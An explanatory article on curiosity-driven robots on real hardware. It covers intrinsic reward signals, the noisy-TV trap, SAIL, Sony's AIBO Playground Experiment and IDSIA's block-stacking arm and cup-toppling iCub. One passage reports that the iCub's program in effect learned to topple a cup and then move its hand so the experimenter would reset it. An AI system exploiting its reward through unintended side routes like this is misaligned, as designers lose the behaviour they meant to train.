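# What curiosity-driven robots did on real hardware

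## What counts as curiosity on a physical robot

A curiosity-driven robot chooses its own actions in order to learn, with no assigned task or outside score. Roboticists have run such robots since at least the early 2000s, including a robot dog on a baby's play mat, several single arms and a humanoid that learned to knock over a cup. Each robot computes an intrinsic reward, a number based on its own experience, and its learning program favours actions that bring more reward. The reward might be high when the last sensor reading was unexpected, or when the robot's predictions have recently improved.

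One reason to let a robot learn without an assigned task is that specifying tasks takes a lot of work. In reinforcement learning, the standard method of learning by trial and error, an engineer writes a reward function for each skill and often designs a series of easier versions of a hard skill. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, argued that this is not practical for the thousands of skills a lifelong learner would need. Engineers also can't rely on their own sense of which version is easier, because one that looks easier to a person can turn out harder for the robot's learning program. The paper modeled its alternative on infants, who ignore the toy an adult has chosen, play with the keys instead, and learn skills that become useful later. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*,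 gave a more practical reason. A robot that learns to predict the results of its actions needs varied data, and rewards from outside are often too rare to lead it to such data.

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, follow the psychologist Daniel Berlyne and call a reward intrinsic only if it compares pieces of information with one another, regardless of what the information stands for. A reward for keeping the battery full is not intrinsic, even though the battery gauge is inside the robot, because it depends on the gauge's number being an energy level. This definition is awkward on hardware, because a reward that ignores what sensor readings mean also ignores damage. The jolt of a collision and the roll of a ball both affect the reward only as sensor values that the robot did or did not predict.

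### The signals

Most of these robots run the same loop. A model predicts the next sensor readings from the current ones and a candidate action. The robot acts, compares the prediction with what it sensed, computes the reward and updates the model. The designs differ in how they define the reward.

Prediction error is the difference between the sensor readings the robot's model predicted and the actual readings, E = ‖predicted − sensed‖. The simplest curious robot uses E as its reward. Learning progress is the rate at which E is falling in one kind of situation, so a robot rewarded for it receives E(earlier) − E(now), with both terms averaged over recent attempts.

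Information gain suits a robot whose model is a set of probabilities. It measures how much one observation changes the model, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ P ln(P/T), where T is the distribution before the observation and P is the distribution after it. Ensemble disagreement requires several models, each trained on a different sample of the same experience. The reward is the variance among their predictions of the same outcome. Pathak and colleagues used five models.

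Novelty strictly means rarity. The reward for an event e is C(1 − P(e)), where C is a constant and P(e) is the fraction of past experience made up of e. But authors use the word loosely and often mean prediction error.

In goal exploration, the robot chooses an outcome as its goal, tries to bring it about, and scores how far the result is from the goal, or how quickly that distance shrinks. Oudeyer and Kaplan classify these methods separately because a robot may predict something well and still have little control over it.

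### A wall, a toy and a flickering light

Suppose a robot can watch a blank wall, a toy, or a light that flickers at random. Its prediction error for the wall stays at 0.1. For the toy, the error starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.4 with practice. For the light, it stays at 0.9.

| Intrinsic reward | Wall | Toy | Light | What the robot watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (after practice) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | The light, for good |
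| Learning progress | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | The toy, until its error stops falling |
| Information gain | Fades fast | Fades | Fades slowly | The light for a while, then nothing in particular |
| Ensemble disagreement | Near zero | High while the models differ | Near zero once the models share an average | The toy |
| Novelty as rarity | One event | One event | One event per pattern | The light, more so the more patterns it has |
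| Progress on self-set goals | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | The toy |

Only the first two rows follow from the error figures alone. For information gain, we also have to assume that the light has a few brightness levels and that the robot counts how often each occurs. Frank, Leitner and colleagues (2014) worked through such a counting model in *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids*. The reward for an action that always ended as expected fell from 0.0589 to 0.0052 in three tries. For an action that kept ending differently, the reward was 0.0283 after three tries and 0.0125 after six. So random outcomes keep rewarding such a robot for longer, but the reward still shrinks as the counts grow.

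Under the disagreement reward, suppose five models have all watched the light long enough to settle on the same guess, half brightness. Each is still wrong by 0.9, but the variance among them is zero, so the light earns no reward. Before the models settled, the light would have attracted this robot too. The rarity reward leads the robot to experience every distinct event equally often. If the wall and the toy count as one event each and the light is either on or off, the light gets half the robot's time; with 98 different patterns, it would get 98 per cent. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) makes a similar distinction for a television screen: a few preset images shown in random order need not distract a curious agent, but an endless series of new ones could hold its attention for ever. In the last row, the three figures are taken as distances between goal and result. A robot rewarded for the largest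 distance, rather than for progress, would go back to the light.

The light is a noise trap, a source of outcomes that no agent can learn to predict and that holds a badly designed curious agent's attention. Much of the literature calls this the noisy-TV problem, and it is as old as the field. According to Frank and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber's first curious agent earned more reward the less predictable its surroundings were, and he switched to rewarding learning progress because that agent fixated on regions it could never predict. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) also lists rewarding a fall in prediction error as the first proposed remedy, and notes that rewarding raw prediction error came back into favour in 2017 anyway.

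Learning progress can also mislead if the programmer computes it carelessly. Suppose a robot compares its current error with its error a moment ago, even if it was doing something different then. It can turn from the light, where its error is 0.9, to the wall, where its error is 0.1, and register progress of 0.8 without having learned anything. That is twice the progress the toy offers. Oudeyer and Kaplan illustrate the problem with a leaf in the wind and a white wall. They solve it by grouping similar situations and measuring progress only within each group.

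The clearest measurements of this trap so far come from simulation. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested agents on a grid of 900 cells, half of which showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the model of an agent rewarded for prediction error had a mean error of about 7.1 on the learnable half, close to the 7.07 that corresponds to pure noise in the other half. With an agent rewarded for progress, the error on the learnable half fell to about 2.9. Pathak and colleagues ran a smaller test with images of handwritten digits, in which one digit was always followed by another image of the same digit, and a second was followed by a random digit. Prediction error kept rewarding the random case, while disagreement fell to almost zero for both. In the simulated maze of *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), a noisy television slowed learning drastically, but some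 agents still learned to reach the goal consistently given enough time.

The same study points out that a weak learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the scene can have the same effect as true randomness. A robot arm has many such limitations. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a bunch of keys, whose movements obey mechanics but which no practical model will predict key by key. Oudeyer and colleagues suggest that a robot that seeks error might find that running fast into a wall gives an unpredictable bounce, and keep doing it, behaviour that they say can "sometimes even be dangerous". They were reasoning about a design, not reporting a real crash, but the example shows how a flaw that wastes a simulated agent's time could damage a physical robot.

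### Robots that only look curious

Much robot research uses the vocabulary of curiosity for something else. In self-supervised data collection, a robot tries many movements and labels the results automatically, for instance by checking whether the gripper closed on anything. If the movements are random or scripted, nothing the robot has learned affects what it does next, so this isn't curiosity, even though nobody supplies a task score during the trials.

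A robot counts as curiosity-driven if an intrinsic reward steers its choice of actions. Pathak and colleagues correctly call their robot self-supervised, since its reward comes from its own models. They put fewer objects on the table than other self-supervised projects did, so that random movement would not be enough to touch them. On a crowded table, a random arm and a curious arm may look much alike for the first hour. Random robots also knock things over, and what they break is useful evidence about unattended manipulation, but not about what a curiosity reward makes a robot prefer.

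The boundary between curious and random exploration is not perfectly sharp, because curious robots usually mix in some random actions to keep from settling too early. They still count as curious if the rest of their choices depend on the reward. Merrick (2010) compared four such reward signals on a Lego Mindstorms robot and found that seeking novelty, interest and competence led to different patterns of exploration, so the choice of reward matters on a real machine too.

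### What hardware changes

The most obvious difference between a simulation and a physical robot is time. A simulation can run faster than real time, or in a thousand copies, but a robot is bound to real time, which, as Frank and colleagues note, makes every experiment time-consuming. This is one reason to use curiosity, since random movement uses so many trials on what the robot already knows. It also makes some curiosity signals more useful than others. A robot can measure prediction error only after it moves, but it can compute the disagreement among its models beforehand and use that to choose the movement.

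Friction and slight bending make a real arm hard to model. The same command may not end in the same place, so the robot's own body is a small source of noise. Parts also wear, and some break. The iCub, the humanoid that Frank and colleagues used, has cables in its shoulders that a careless controller "can and will break". Experimenters therefore often limit the commands a curious robot can carry out. They may give it only motor primitives, which are pre-programmed movements such as a push or a bite whose parameters the robot sets. Or they may add a safety layer, a low-level controller that overrides or deflects commands that would cause a collision or strain.

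The surroundings do not restart either. If a simulated agent shoves everything off the table, the objects are back at the next episode. A physical robot needs a reset, in which a person or a mechanism returns the objects to a usable state, and until then it can learn only from the empty table. People also walk through the room, which was a practical difficulty in what may be the first hardware run.

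### SAIL turns its head

In *Novelty and Reinforcement Learning in the Value System of Developmental Robots*, Huang and Weng (2002) used SAIL, a human-sized robot with two cameras, built at Michigan State University. At each step, the robot could turn its neck left, turn it right, or keep it still, and the neck had seven positions. Because people kept coming and going in front of the cameras, the experimenters limited the robot to fewer than 50 remembered states.

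SAIL's novelty signal was prediction error, with each component of the input scaled by the usual size of its own error. A person could also press a "good" or a "bad" button, and the robot's reward was a weighted sum of novelty and the two button signals, with punishment weighted most and novelty least. The reward was therefore partly a task reward, which weakens the first result on the robot. After about five minutes of free looking, the experimenters moved a toy on one side and SAIL kept looking at it for about 20 steps, but they were also rewarding it for staying. A second run separated novelty from the button signals more clearly. For the first 200 steps the experimenters kept the toy moving, and "stay" had the highest learned value of the three actions. At step 205 they began to punish staying. Its value became negative, and turning left, which earned the most praise, then had the highest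 value.

In the simulated version, with novelty as the only reward and a still scene, the view stopped being novel after about 300 steps, and the agent then chose its actions roughly evenly. Huang and Weng next simulated a moving toy by showing one of several images at random whenever the agent faced straight ahead, and the agent kept staring in that direction. They reported this as the intended preference for novelty. It may be one as a model of an infant's gaze, but by the definition above it is a noise trap. A human trainer got the agent out of it by punishing staring and rewarding a turn to the right.

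Frank and colleagues call SAIL "possibly the first" system of this kind on hardware, but an earlier robot may qualify. Thrun (1993), in *Exploration and Model Building in Mobile Robot Domains*, presented COLUMBUS, a mobile robot that explored by driving to the regions where its model had least confidence while avoiding obstacles. If those results come from the physical robot rather than a simulator, COLUMBUS predates SAIL by nine years. However, its job was to map its environment, so whether it had "no task" depends on how strictly one reads the phrase.

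### Three grades of evidence

Most papers about curious robots are written to show that a method learns well. They mention what the robot hit or pushed out of reach only in passing, if at all, and the evidence for these events falls into three grades.

The best evidence of curiosity is a count or rate of what the robot did, preferably compared with a control. When Pathak and colleagues tested their trained arm on objects new to it, it touched something in about 67 per cent of its actions, compared with 17 per cent for an arm acting at random. Each method was tested on only 80 actions, but the figures are specific enough for a reader to dispute.

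Huang and Weng also describe the robot's behavior qualitatively, writing that SAIL learned to attend to salient things and neglect unimportant ones. They watched the robot, so they can reasonably say this, but "salient" is their interpretation, and the plots show only the values of three neck movements.

The lowest grade of evidence is the procedural remark, a line in a methods section about how the experimenters kept things running. Pathak and colleagues mention that after 100 interactions, or when no objects were left in front of the arm, "objects are replaced manually". They weren't trying to prove anything about displaced objects, so the remark is fairly trustworthy. It shows that the experimenters planned for an empty workspace, but not how often that happened, where the objects went, or whether any of them broke.

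## The AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat

In the early 2000s, a group at the Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Paris began running curiosity programs on AIBO, Sony's robot dog. In their best-known study, the Playground Experiment, they put an AIBO on a baby's play mat with some toys and let it choose its own movements for hours, with learning progress as the only reward. They logged every action, so it is possible to see how the robot spent its time.

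In an earlier and simpler experiment, described in *Motivational principles for visual know-how development*, Kaplan and Oudeyer had an AIBO develop visual skills from internal motivation alone. That robot had only one kind of activity, moving its head and predicting where bright points would appear. A robot with several activities could appear to make progress just by switching between them, as with the leaf and the white wall. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* explains that a wheeled robot could do this by bumping into walls at random and then stopping to look at them. Their remedy, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), measures progress separately for each kind of situation.

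### How the program chooses a movement

After every action, IAC stores the action's settings and the sensor readings from before and after it as one experience. All experiences start in one group, called a region. When a region holds more than a fixed number of experiences, the program splits it in two. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2005), the first report of the AIBO on the mat, set this limit at 50.

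To split a region, the program compares possible cuts, such as "crouch depth below 0.3" against "crouch depth above 0.3", and keeps the one that leaves the outcomes in each half most alike. Formally, it minimises n₁V₁ + n₂V₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of experiences in the two halves, and V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the sensor readings that followed them. The program handles the settings and readings as unlabelled numbers, so any division into activities such as biting and hitting comes from these cuts. Regions split as they fill up, so the divisions become finest where the robot has practised most.

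Each region has its own predictor. On the mat, the predictor found the most similar experience stored in its region and predicted the same outcome. IAC squares the prediction error. The three sensors could each read only 0 or 1, so the squared error, e, is the number of sensors the predictor got wrong.

Each region has its own list of past errors, which grows only when the robot visits that region. If the robot last tried to bite an hour ago, the error from its next bite is listed directly after the error from that earlier bite, and whatever the robot did in between doesn't affect the list. IAC therefore avoids rewarding the robot for switching activities.

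Learning progress is then the fall in the region's average error:

L = ⟨e(t − 15)⟩ − ⟨e(t)⟩

Here ⟨e(t)⟩ is the mean of the last 26 errors up to visit t. The 15 and the 26 are typical settings from Oudeyer and Kaplan's *Discovering communication* (2006). The two averages share 11 errors, which cancel out, so their difference is the sum of the oldest 15 errors in the last 41 visits minus the sum of the newest 15, divided by 26.

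To choose its next action, the program samples possible actions, finds the region each would fall into, and picks the action whose region showed the highest L when the robot was last there. It also chooses some actions at random, typically 20 per cent in the first report and 35 per cent in the 2007 journal paper by Oudeyer and colleagues.

### A worked example

Suppose the program has formed four regions and the robot has visited each at least 41 times. The numbers are invented.

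| Region | Errors in oldest 15 visits | Errors in newest 15 visits | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at empty mat | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Biting towards a toy that fits in the mouth | 12 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Hitting towards a hanging toy | 10 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Looking where people walk past | 7 | 7 | 0 |

After thirty more bites, the two counts might be 4 and 3, so progress on biting is down to 0.04. Progress on hitting is still 0.08 because the robot has not been hitting anything. That is now the highest figure, so the robot turns to the hanging toy. If its predictions there improve quickly, the figure rises and the robot stays with the toy. The robot moves from biting to hitting even though no part of the program ranks hitting as harder.

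The last row is a small noise trap, and its zero is an average. If the predictor is right half the time by luck, the counts for two sets of 15 visits will typically differ by about 3 either way, which gives a learning progress of about plus or minus 0.1. The positive value is enough to exceed the 0.08 for hitting. So noise can still attract the robot under IAC, but the visits are shorter because new errors bring the figure down again.

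The evidence that the program copes with noise comes from a simulated robot on wheels, which Oudeyer and colleagues placed in a room with a toy that reacted to the robot's sounds. One band of pitches made the toy move at random, a second made it stop, and a third made it jump to the robot. The program had to predict the distance to the toy. It concentrated first on making the toy jump, when the distance was always near zero, and then on making it stop, when the distance depended on how the robot drove. It seldom made the sounds that set the toy moving at random. Over 100 simulated runs, it finished learning about the stopped toy roughly 2.6 times faster than a program that acted at random, although the random program was ahead early on. It also did better than a program that sought out its largest errors. The group made these comparisons only in simulation.

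### The robot, the toys and the sensors

The AIBO on the mat could not walk because the experimenters had blocked its back legs. It had its head, mouth and two front legs to explore with (Oudeyer, Baranes and Kaplan, 2013, *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Real World Sensorimotor Skills with Developmental Constraints*).

The robot had three motor primitives, which were turning its head, bashing and biting, and five parameters controlled them. Two set the head's pan and tilt. Two set the strength and angle of a bash, which was a swing of one front leg. The fifth set how deeply the robot crouched to bite, and it bit in the direction its head was facing. A value of −1 switched a primitive off. The robot could turn its head while bashing or biting, but could not bash and bite in the same action.

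The three sensors gave yes-or-no readings. The experimenters had stuck visual tags on the toys, and the camera detected whether one was in view. A sensor in the cheek detected whether something was in the mouth, and an infrared distance sensor detected whether something was swinging in front of the robot's head. The infrared sensor made bashing harder to learn than biting, because the robot had to hit the toy and face it at the same time. It also picked up people walking around the mat, and the experimenters did nothing to keep them away.

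Oudeyer and Kaplan's later version of the set-up had two toys. One was an elephant's ear that formed part of the mat. The robot could bite it, but bashing it had no effect that the sensors could detect. The other was a soft toy that hung within reach of the front legs but too far away to bite.

When the robot moves at random, most of its bites and bashes miss, so the mouth sensor and the sensor that detects swinging objects nearly always read 0.

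Oudeyer and colleagues stress that they never programmed the robot to bite or bash particular toys, which is true of the reward, but they largely chose biting as a possible activity. They supplied a biting movement, a toy that fitted in the mouth and a sensor for things in the mouth, and the robot had few other ways to change its sensor readings. The reward accounts for when the robot bit the ear and how long it kept biting.

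### What the robot did

The 2007 paper describes one run on the physical robot in detail. The experimenters plotted how often the robot looked, bit and bashed over windows of 100 actions, and where it looked and how often it succeeded over windows of 200. They used its head position to work out where it was looking.

At first the program had only one region, so every action seemed equally promising and the robot acted at random. It rarely saw a toy and almost never bit or hit one. Then it stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head. After that it bit in all directions, without facing the toy it could bite, and then bashed in all directions, without facing the toy it could hit. Next it returned to just looking, but kept its head turned towards the area around one of the toys, so that the toy went in and out of view. It then concentrated on biting the toy it could bite, often successfully,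 in two separate periods. In the last period, it faced the toy it could hit and bashed at it.

In a later experiment, Oudeyer and Kaplan saw behaviour similar to this biting at nothing. They explain that results are easier to predict when the robot uses one part of its body at a time. The program can therefore make progress by telling its movements apart before it has learned anything about toys. In the first report, Oudeyer and colleagues interpret the early period of looking around in a similar way, as the robot learning that most of the mat had no toys on it.

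The order also matches the number of parameters each action takes. Looking takes two, biting takes three (pan, tilt and crouch depth) and bashing takes four. Oudeyer and colleagues see this as a gradual rise in complexity that nobody had programmed.

These periods were mixed because, at the typical setting, about a third of the robot's actions were random throughout. It still bashed and bit occasionally when its reward favoured looking, and those random blows also matter to anyone interested in what a curious robot strikes.

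The run in the first report went differently. After random movement and a period of looking, the robot began biting and bashing in the same phase. It then often faced the toys but didn't match its action to the toy, so it might bash the one it could only bite. In the last phase, it matched the action to the toy. Oudeyer and colleagues write that these matched actions were at times 30 times as frequent as under random choice. Random choice produced so few of them that even 30 times as many could be a modest share of what the robot did, so the multiple is hard to judge without the underlying rate. They also note that they divided the run into phases themselves to make it easier to explain.

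The group repeated the experiment several times on real robots but did not report the exact number of runs. The details differed in every run, though the order of behaviors seemed somewhat regular.

### The 200 runs took place in simulation

To find out how typical the order was, Oudeyer and colleagues needed far more runs than they could do on the real robot. They had the AIBO carry out several thousand actions and recorded the readings before and after each one. They fitted a model to these records using locally weighted regression, which predicts an outcome mainly from the most similar recorded cases. They then ran IAC 200 times on this model instead of on the robot.

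The full sequence appeared in 34 per cent of those simulated runs. It included a period of just looking, then badly aimed biting before well-aimed biting, and badly aimed bashing before well-aimed bashing. Every run included a period in which the simulated robot regularly bit the right toy, and 78 per cent of runs included one in which it regularly bashed the right toy.

Oudeyer and colleagues call 34 per cent high, given how many different orders are possible. They do not calculate how often the sequence would occur by chance, so it is difficult to judge how high it is. Some parts of the sequence were much more consistent than others. A focus on biting came before a focus on bashing in 92 per cent of runs, and badly aimed biting came before well-aimed biting in 93 per cent, but badly aimed bashing came before well-aimed bashing in only 57 per cent. In one of the unusual runs plotted in the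 paper, the simulated robot focused on bashing the right toy before anything else.

Most simulated runs did not follow the full sequence seen in the published physical run. The more reliable findings are that the program moved from one activity to another and ended up using the toys in ways that random movement rarely would. A model fitted to real data preserves some of the robot's quirks, such as a camera that misses a tag, but leaves out anything that changes during a run, such as a motor that loosens or a toy that slips.

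### A second robot that answers

In the 2006 follow-up, Oudeyer and Kaplan let the AIBO make and hear sounds. It could now set the pitch and length of a sound, which brought its action settings to seven, and sense the pitch and length of sounds it heard, which brought its sensor readings to five. They also put a second AIBO nearby and called it the adult. The adult did not learn, but it repeated the learner's sounds in a lower voice, and only when the learner was facing it while making them. The learner's camera detected the adult in the same way as any other tagged object.

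A run took about half a day. The learner moved randomly at first, then concentrated on one part of its body at a time, often with an unsuitable target. For example, it tried to bite the adult and barked at the elephant's ear. Later it tried biting the ear and bashing the hanging toy, and often succeeded. Finally, it came to prefer making sounds at the adult and listening to the replies.

The reward did not refer to sounds or other robots. Oudeyer and Kaplan attribute the robot's late preference for vocalizing to its sensors. A bite or a hit registered as a yes-or-no event, but the other robot's replies varied continuously in pitch and length, so they took longer to learn. By the same reasoning, the robot should lose interest once it can predict the replies well. In most runs, the robot turned to vocalizing after the toys, though the order of some stages varied and the paper gives no count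 of runs.

The title *Discovering communication* suggests more than the experiment showed, but Oudeyer and Kaplan concede that a sound could only trigger a reply in this set-up, and that echoing sounds is not linguistic communication. They claim only that the program ended up practising vocal exchanges without a separate drive to communicate or any information that its voice differed from its legs. The run supports this claim, with the caveat that the experimenters had placed a source of learnable replies within earshot.

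Making sounds was also one of the few things the robot could do without touching anything. It came last because it was harder to learn. The reward does not favor gentle behavior, and if the elephant's ear had been the hardest thing on the mat to predict, the robot might well have ended up biting it.

### Why little could go wrong

The reports of the two play-mat experiments mention no broken toys, worn joints or falls. This is weak evidence that nothing broke, because the reports were about learning, but the set-up left few opportunities for damage.

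The robot could not leave its place, so it could reach only what the experimenters had put near it. In the 2006 version, one of the two toys was part of the mat and the other hung in the air, so both were difficult to push out of reach. The robot could not bite or bash the adult robot, which sat too far away.

The learning program also had no direct control over the motors. According to Oudeyer and colleagues, when the program selected a bash, a lower-level controller chose the leg, took a template path for its tip, and corrected the motors about 1,000 times a second to follow that path, even if something pushed against the leg. The program could set how strong the swing was, but it could not create a new way of using the leg. Biting also followed a fixed pattern of crouching, opening the mouth and closing it.

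Each action took about a second, and the robot waited for its movements to finish before choosing its next action. By then, a toy it had hit was hanging still again. Oudeyer and colleagues say this gave them an environment with "no memory", in which every action began with the objects in the same state.

This mattered because the robot took too many actions in a run for anyone to keep putting a toy back by hand. The 2007 paper gives the length of a run as nearly a day in one place and several hours in another. It also estimates that three million experiences would take about 34 days to collect, which is roughly one action a second. At that rate, the robot would take more than 10,000 actions in three hours and more than 80,000 in a full day.

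Oudeyer and colleagues chose a memoryless environment so that the robot could learn the results of its actions in a reasonable time, and to avoid the more complicated methods needed when an action's benefits come only later. Blocking the robot's legs and giving it ready-made movements also reduced the number of things it had to learn. The same restrictions made the robot fairly harmless, although the group did not present them as protection.

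Oudeyer and colleagues later made a general argument for such limits. A robot can tell whether an activity offers learning progress only by trying it for a while, and the real world contains more activities than any robot could try in its lifetime. In their example, a baby with a book might learn how it flies when thrown, how it tastes, and what noise it makes when torn. Curiosity alone therefore cannot determine what to explore, and something else has to rule out most of the possibilities beforehand. They proposed, among other things, ready-made movements, guidance from people, and goal exploration.

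### What a mat without memory hides

The play mat setup excluded cases like the torn book. The baby can throw a book many times but can tear each page only once, and each tear leaves less of the book to learn from.

If a hard bash had knocked the hanging toy off its string for good, IAC's formula for learning progress implies that the robot would have turned to something else. The predictor for that region would keep predicting a swing, so its errors would rise and learning progress would turn negative. Random actions would still bring the robot back now and then, and each visit would add an experience in which nothing swung. The errors would slowly fall, and because IAC rewards falling errors, the robot would earn a small reward for learning that the toy was gone.

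The calculation includes no penalty for the loss itself. The three sensors also could not have detected damage, because a torn toy and an intact one give the same reading as long as both carry a tag and swing when hit.

The program also could not have predicted the loss, because on the mat it considered only the progress it expected from the next action. A program that added up expected progress over a longer future would have some reason to keep a toy intact while there was still something to learn from it. Oudeyer and colleagues list this short horizon among the limits of their system, because a robot in the real world often has to take several unrewarding actions before it reaches something worth learning. But a longer horizon would protect a toy only for a time, because once the robot could predict everything the toy did, what happens when it breaks might be the only thing left to learn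 about it.

The 200 simulated runs rely on the same simplification. The experimenters could fit an accurate model because the outcome of each action did not depend on what the robot had done to the toys before. If toys could fall or roll away, the model would have to include their positions, and some runs might end early with nothing in reach. The figures of 100 per cent for biting and 78 per cent for bashing apply to a mat where neither toy can be lost.

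A toy comes to rest after a second, but the robot's gears and motors keep any wear that each swing causes. The play-mat reports include no measurements of this wear, which becomes more important as runs get longer. In 2013, Oudeyer and colleagues wrote that most experiments of this kind on real robots lasted a few minutes, or a few hours at best, and that their long-term goal was a robot that keeps acquiring skills for at least a month.

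## Curious arms and fingers that learned to topple, stack and tap

The AIBO's program looked only one action ahead, and nothing the robot did on its mat had lasting effects. Researchers at IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, later gave three robots curiosity programs that could plan several actions ahead. Two of them, an arm that stacked blocks and a humanoid that knocked over a cup, handled objects that stayed where they fell. The third, which the laboratory developed with partners in Pisa, was a single finger that felt cloth, paper and plastic.

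### A tower without a reward for stacking

In *Learning Skills from Play* (2012), Ngo, Luciw and colleagues described a Katana robot arm with an overhead camera and four coloured wooden cubes, each 25 mm wide. The arm repeatedly picked up a block at random, put it down, moved out of the camera's view and checked whether the block had stayed in place. The program used curiosity only to choose where to put the block, and before each placement it predicted "stable" or "falling".

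The program described each possible spot by two numbers, the height of the stack already there and a measure of support. To measure support, it took the centre of the spot and four points three pixels from the centre, and counted how many of the five lay inside an outline drawn around the blocks underneath. Each height had its own predictor, because placement errors add up as a stack grows.

The reward was the fall in the program's uncertainty about its prediction, a close relative of information gain. The uncertainty is

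η = √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

where x is a list of zeros and ones that encodes the support count, and A is a running tally of the placements tried so far at that height. The reward is η before the placement minus η after it. With the settings the group used in simulation, the first try of a placement at an untouched height earns 0.60, the second 0.18 and the third 0.10.

Neither x nor A records whether the block fell, so a collapse earned the same reward as a block that stayed put. The arm built towers because it planned ahead. It could learn about placing a block on a stack of two only when such a stack existed, so the program also estimated how likely each placement was to lead to each height, and used those estimates to plan. Keeping a tower standing was therefore useful as long as it let the arm reach heights where the uncertainty was still large.

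In the published run of 56 placements, the arm first put blocks on the table and then on single blocks. Sometimes a block stayed on top of another, but the arm kept trying single blocks until the expected learning from them dropped. It then turned to stacks of two. Each placement took several seconds, so the movements alone probably took minutes rather than hours.

Frank and colleagues, from the same laboratory, write that the arm learned to build a tower without any explicit reward for stacking, but that it relied on pre-programmed pick-and-place movements and specially designed image features. The program distinguished situations by stack height alone, so the arm could reach a new one only by building upwards. If the engineers had described the table by the gaps between blocks, the same reward might have led the arm to make rows.

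Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted the arm to learn to place blocks stably and stack them, and that in a more developmental system the designers would not know in advance what the robot would learn. Curiosity determined which height to work on, what degree of block support to try, and when to move on. The engineers supplied the movements and the concept of height, and they limited stacks to three blocks because the arm could reach few positions for a fourth.

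The physical evidence comes from a single run, in which the program wrongly judged a well-supported placement on a stack of two to be unstable, apparently because the camera had trouble with the green block. The group compared curiosity with random placement only in simulation, using eight blocks and averaging three trials. Curiosity gave the more accurate predictions in the long run, but a program that tried everything once was ahead early on.

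No one had to tidy up fallen blocks, because the arm could pick them up like any others. But its gripper could not safely push against a surface, and the arm had no force sensor to detect such a push. A person therefore acted as a "safety monitor" and moved a block slightly if the gripper was about to hit it. The group would have liked to use a force signal as a negative reward, a kind of pain. At one point a movement failed, and they restored the blocks and the program to their earlier state and restarted the experiment. They do not say how often the person stepped in, so the number of near-collisions is unknown.

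### How the iCub came to topple a cup

*Continual Curiosity-Driven Skill Acquisition from High-Dimensional Video Inputs for Humanoid Robots* (Kompella, Stollenga and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with an iCub humanoid that used no hand-designed image features. The robot stood next to a table with a plastic cup within reach of its right hand. Its program received 75 by 100 pixel greyscale images from each of the robot's two camera eyes, and had no way of recognising the cup, the experimenter or the robot's hand.

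The engineers restricted the robot's movements much more than its vision. They computed a map of safe poses in advance, which kept the right hand in a plane parallel to the table, the left hand out of the way and the head pointed at the table. The map gave the right hand 50 positions. The robot had six actions: moving the hand one step in any of four directions, opening it and closing it.

The program used three intrinsic rewards. The first, the curiosity reward proper, was learning progress, measured as the fall in error as the program learned a slow feature. A slow feature is a number computed from the images that changes slowly even when individual pixels change quickly. Once the error was low enough, the program saved the feature and switched to the second reward, |y(t) − y(t − 1)|, where y is the feature's value. This reward was highest for the movements that changed the feature most,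 and those movements became a stored skill. The third reward, prediction error, guided the robot's hand, once a feature had been saved, towards images that the saved features did not fit.

At first the robot could explore only by moving its hand at random. Eventually the hand displaced or toppled the cup, and after a while the experimenter stood it up again. The slow feature that the program learned from these images had two main values, one for an upright cup and one for a toppled cup. The second reward then produced a skill that moved the hand beside the cup and knocked it over.

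After the cup had fallen, the skill also moved the hand to the east side of the grid. Kompella and colleagues explain that the experimenter happened to replace the cup only when the hand was far to the east. The reward formula counts a change in either direction, so standing the cup up produced about as much reward as knocking it over. The program had in effect learned to topple the cup and then get it replaced by moving the hand east, without any representation of the person who replaced it.

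### From toppling to grasping

Once the program had saved the toppling feature, it no longer earned a curiosity reward for images that this feature explained. It added two ways of exploring based on the toppling skill. The robot could either carry out the skill and then explore, or explore with an initial preference for the positions and actions that had earned the most reward during toppling.

With this second method, the robot at first knocked the cup over again. That earned nothing new, so the preference faded and the robot tried neighbouring actions. Eventually it closed its hand around the cup. The saved feature did not fit the resulting images, so the prediction error was high and the robot tried the same thing again. It succeeded in 77 of 91 attempts, and most of the failures came early. The program then made learning progress on the new images, saved a second feature for whether the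 cup was in the hand, and learned a skill that moved the hand to the cup and grasped it. The group reports the run's length in camera samples, not hours. The reward estimates shown for grasping come from 8,000 samples.

A later stage added an outside reward for dropping the cup in any of five positions. The group estimated the chance of doing this by random movement at about 1 in 100,000. The robot succeeded by grasping the cup first and exploring from there. Curiosity had made the task reachable, but the outside reward led the robot to keep picking up and placing the cup, which it did until the group removed the reward.

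The robot learned toppling first, then grasping, then placing. Kompella and colleagues attribute this order to the curiosity algorithm, which should learn the easiest unknown thing first. That fits the move from toppling to grasping, but it explains less about why toppling came first. The algorithm uses its curiosity reward to choose among ways of exploring, and at the start there was only one, random hand movements. The robot therefore first learned what those movements usually did to a cup, which was to topple it.

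The moving hand usually knocked the cup over. The group puts the chance of a random grasp at 1 in 300, or one of six actions in one of 50 positions, whereas toppling the cup only required bumping into it. The fallen cup also produced predictable images, so the toppling feature was easy to learn.

The experimenter also affected the result. The group suggests that without a person to replace the cup, the robot might have learned to push it, as a simulated iCub had in their earlier work. Once toppled, a cup that nobody stands up again can only be pushed.

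### Is toppling a fault?

The robot's first skill was knocking over cups. This would be a nuisance in a kitchen, but it was harmless in the laboratory because the cup was plastic and a person was there to put it back. The group deliberately chose a safe setting for developing skills such as toppling and grasping, and it counts toppling as a success.

The evidence is consistent with toppling being the easiest reliable effect within reach. It took little precision and made a large, similar change in the images each time. The program also stopped getting a curiosity reward for toppling after learning it, which is evidence against a lasting preference for knocking things over.

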